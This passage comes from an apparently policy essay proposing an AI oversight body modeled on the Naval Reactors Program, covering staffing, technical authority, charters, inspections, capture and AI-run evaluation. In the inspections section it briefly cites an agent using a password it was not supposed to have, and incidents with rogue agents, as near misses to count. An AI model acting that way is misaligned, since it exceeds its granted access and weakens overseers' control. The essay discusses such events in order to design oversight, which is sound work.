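| 5% | 77% | 19 | 88 |
| 10% | 59% | 25 | 104 |
| 15% | 44% | 34 | 125 |
| 25% | 24% | 63 | 193 |

If the body lost 25% of its staff each year instead of 10%, it would have to recruit about 63 people a year instead of 25. Each senior staff member would also have more than three juniors to supervise instead of fewer than two. If 10% of recruits failed the course, the body would have to recruit about 70 people a year at the higher loss rate and 28 at the lower one.

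High turnover is expensive enough to justify better pay. At a 25% loss, the body employs about 89 more juniors than at 10%. If each costs £100,000 a year, the extra £8.9 million would be enough for a body with the lower turnover to pay all 164 of its evaluators about £54,000 more each. Nobody knows whether a raise of that size would reduce losses that much, particularly since the companies could raise their own offers. But a body that ignored the cost of replacing people would underestimate what it could afford to pay.

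A separate technical career track would also help. Evaluators should be able to earn more by qualifying on harder tests, without having to become managers. That would avoid the kind of resignations Rickover had among his engineering officers.

Unlike the Navy, the body could also hire experienced people from AI companies, universities and evaluation firms. If outsiders filled five of the 15 vacancies each year, the body could manage with about 42 recruits a year, assuming 25% of them left annually. It would have to hire outsiders in its early years, because a body that opened in 2027 and hired only new graduates would have no senior evaluators until 2032. The British institute dates only from 2023, so none of its staff can have five years' experience there before 2028.

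### Who can say no

If an AI body copied technical direction, a named evaluator with signature authority would decide whether a developer had produced enough evidence for its next step, such as training a larger model or giving an agent internet access. Some of the works Hatz reviewed recommend a similar rule from civilian nuclear regulation, requiring the developer to show that a risk stays below a fixed limit.

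This requires a law and knowledge that evaluators don't yet have. A naval engineer can explain why a weld will crack, but an AI evaluator may only be able to say that the tests so far found nothing, which is a poor basis for approving or blocking a model. The body could start with narrower decisions that it can defend, such as checking whether a model is properly isolated during training, whether the company keeps complete logs of what its agents do, and whether staff reported the last incident on time. An evaluator could halt work that failed one of these checks without predicting how the model would behave in the world.

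Companies already pause work voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But Anthropic decided when to pause and for how long. An oversight body with technical authority could make that decision for a company that didn't want to pause.

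The body would also need a way to hear from people who disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative who argues the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. This goes further than the Program's written dissents, which carry the engineer's name. Anonymity makes it harder to question the person who knows the details, but it would protect an evaluator who hopes to work someday for the company they evaluate.

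### Writing a charter early

A charter would protect against the rapid changes of director and informal new reporting line seen at CAISI. A law modeled on the 1982 executive order could require the director to be technically qualified, set an eight-year term, and require two officials to agree on a dismissal. It should also guarantee a budget and access to AI models. The Program never had to ask for access to its reactors because the government owned them.

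Creating such a body in the United States would be politically difficult but not impossible. After the November 2026 elections, 80,000 Hours, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it expects a bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 and at least 250. Even if every Democrat voted for the charter, it would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 more representatives. Smaller measures, such as mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, look easier to pass, and a future oversight body could use both.

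Britain's government could get a law through Parliament more easily, but so far it has relied on cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking AI companies to be open about risks and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He wants G20 countries to agree on principles in 2027, including checks by independent experts. Such an agreement could give the institute more influence abroad, but it wouldn't oblige a company to hand over a model unless governments also passed laws.

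Another problem is that a charter for AI oversight would have to be written before anyone knew which methods worked, whereas Reagan's order preserved an organization that had worked for 33 years. NASA redesigned its technical authority after about a year, which a law could have made harder. Congress or Parliament would do better to set the director's term, the budget and the right of access in law, and leave the choice of tests to the staff.

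### Inspecting the companies

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the Program's field representatives, but the Program controls its representatives' careers. An embedded AI evaluator should work for the oversight body, stay at a company for two or three years, and then return to a job the company can't influence. The evaluator would need access to internal models and logs at any hour, including during training. If the company chose the evaluator and could end the arrangement, the evaluator would have a good reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

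Inspectors should count small deviations, such as an agent using a password it wasn't supposed to have or someone switching off a monitoring system for an afternoon. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry, explains that reliability engineers study near misses as well as failures. AI companies probably have many near misses to count, since their agents carry out huge numbers of tasks. According to ASPI, the Australian government is planning a law that would require companies to report incidents with rogue agents. That law would cover the serious cases, but the oversight body would have to ask for the minor ones itself.

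Deciding when to inspect an AI model is harder than deciding when to inspect a ship, because a model can improve a great deal between yearly visits. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers: a regular date, a set increase in computing power, and the appearance of a listed ability. The companies' own safety policies used the second trigger in 2025, but at different intervals. OpenAI retested after every doubling of effective computing power (which includes gains from better methods), Anthropic after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Over a 36-fold increase, OpenAI's schedule would require five tests and Google DeepMind's would require two.

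The cheating at Charleston shows the risk of reusing test questions. If the questions in an AI test get into a model's training data, the model's high scores will look like progress. The body should write new questions for each inspection and keep them away from the developers. It would also have to test its own evaluators by occasionally giving them a model with a planted fault and seeing who finds it.

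### Three ways to organize it

An oversight body could be a government regulator, an inspectorate that the companies run together, or a government project that builds advanced AI itself.

| | Regulator | Industry-run inspectorate | Government operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The companies | The companies | The government |
| How it enforces decisions | Fines, or refusing a license | Pressure from other members | Direct orders |
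| Where its experts come from | Its own recruits | Its own staff and people on loan | The project's staff |
| Nearest nuclear example | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | INPO | Naval Reactors |
| Main danger | Knowing less than the companies | Members going easy on each other | Nobody outside can check it |

The operator is the closest copy of the Program, because one organization would design, run and regulate its own systems. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make such an organization safer but doesn't argue that the government should create one. She would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or block major steps, and let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. She also wants the team that monitors risks to be separate from the people who manage them. The board would correct a weakness in the Program, which is that nobody at headquarters can overrule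 a director who starts to put the schedule ahead of safety.

A government project would still be under great pressure to hurry, since its main purpose would probably be to beat China. Such a project also looks unlikely for now because, according to ASPI, Trump has rejected nationalizing the AI laboratories.

An industry inspectorate could start soonest, and inspectors borrowed from rival companies would understand the technology. But AI companies may have less reason to cooperate than INPO's members, who feared that another meltdown would close all their plants. An AI company might expect a competitor's accident to bring it new customers, at least if governments didn't respond by restricting everyone. AI companies would also worry about letting rivals see unreleased models, a problem that power companies selling electricity in different regions hardly had. Foreign companies, or groups that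 publish open-weight models, could refuse to join.

A regulator would be slower to set up than the other two forms and would struggle most with recruitment, but it could insist on access. The other two also partly depend on a regulator. INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back it up, and a government operator would need an outside inspector. On balance, the most promising design is a regulator with its own large technical staff. It would borrow company experts for inspections, but never let them inspect their own employer or see a direct competitor's secrets. These restrictions would leave fewer experts to borrow than INPO had, so many would have to come from universities and evaluation firms.

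### Capture, secrecy and insularity

Regulators can come to depend on the companies they regulate. When the British government set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies added £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The lab will track biological threats, not inspect the companies, and the credits may be very useful. The same gift would be a serious problem for an oversight body, because its staff would build their tests around the donors' products and could lose much of their computing power by offending them. A compulsory fee on every large developer would provide the resources without letting any company withdraw them.

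Staff would also move between the body and the companies. Banning this would drive away recruits who might want to work in industry later. A paid waiting period of one year would cost less than losing them, and the body could set a longer ban on evaluators inspecting their former employers.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed report on how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. But the Program's classified records are one reason outsiders can't judge how close its reactors have come to an accident. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a national security matter could overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Hatz's review also cites scholars of the early nuclear age who argue that secrecy damages an organization's own deliberations and other people's trust in it. An AI body could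 withhold the dangerous details and still publish how many models it tested, how many failed and how many incidents each company reported. If it had to delay a result, it could announce a release date.

Insularity is harder to fix with a rule. A closed career system teaches everyone the same habits, and AI evaluators who all had the same training might share the same mistaken idea about how models fail. The Program's two laboratories review each other's work. An AI body could do something similar by giving the same model to two teams, one of its own and one from outside, and comparing their findings before either team sees the other's report. The body would have to pay for each evaluation twice, but the field is too young to assume that the official method is right.

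### When AI does the evaluating

AI systems could soon do much of the evaluators' work, such as writing test questions and reading millions of lines of logs. This would ease the staffing problem, and a small body might not manage without it, but it would also remove the routine tasks on which junior evaluators learn. Suppose the body that needs 25 recruits a year uses AI to halve the junior work and cuts its intake to 13. Five years later, only seven or eight people would reach the senior level each year, to fill 15 vacancies. The body would save money from the first budget, but the shortage would appear only after most of the people who made the decision had left.

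The AI evaluators would need checking too. A model might miss a flaw that it shares with the model it is testing, especially if the same company built both. The oversight body could use models from different developers and plant known faults to see how many each one finds. It could also have people repeat a random sample of the tests by hand. If they repeated 5% of 2,000 tests a year, those 100 tests would be enough to notice if the AI was often wrong, but probably too few to catch a failure that happened once in 1,000.

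The hand-run tests would also train staff, much as submarine crews practice for faults that automatic systems usually handle. The tests would look inefficient in any year they found nothing. Someone in the finance ministry would eventually propose stopping them, so the director would need the authority to refuse.
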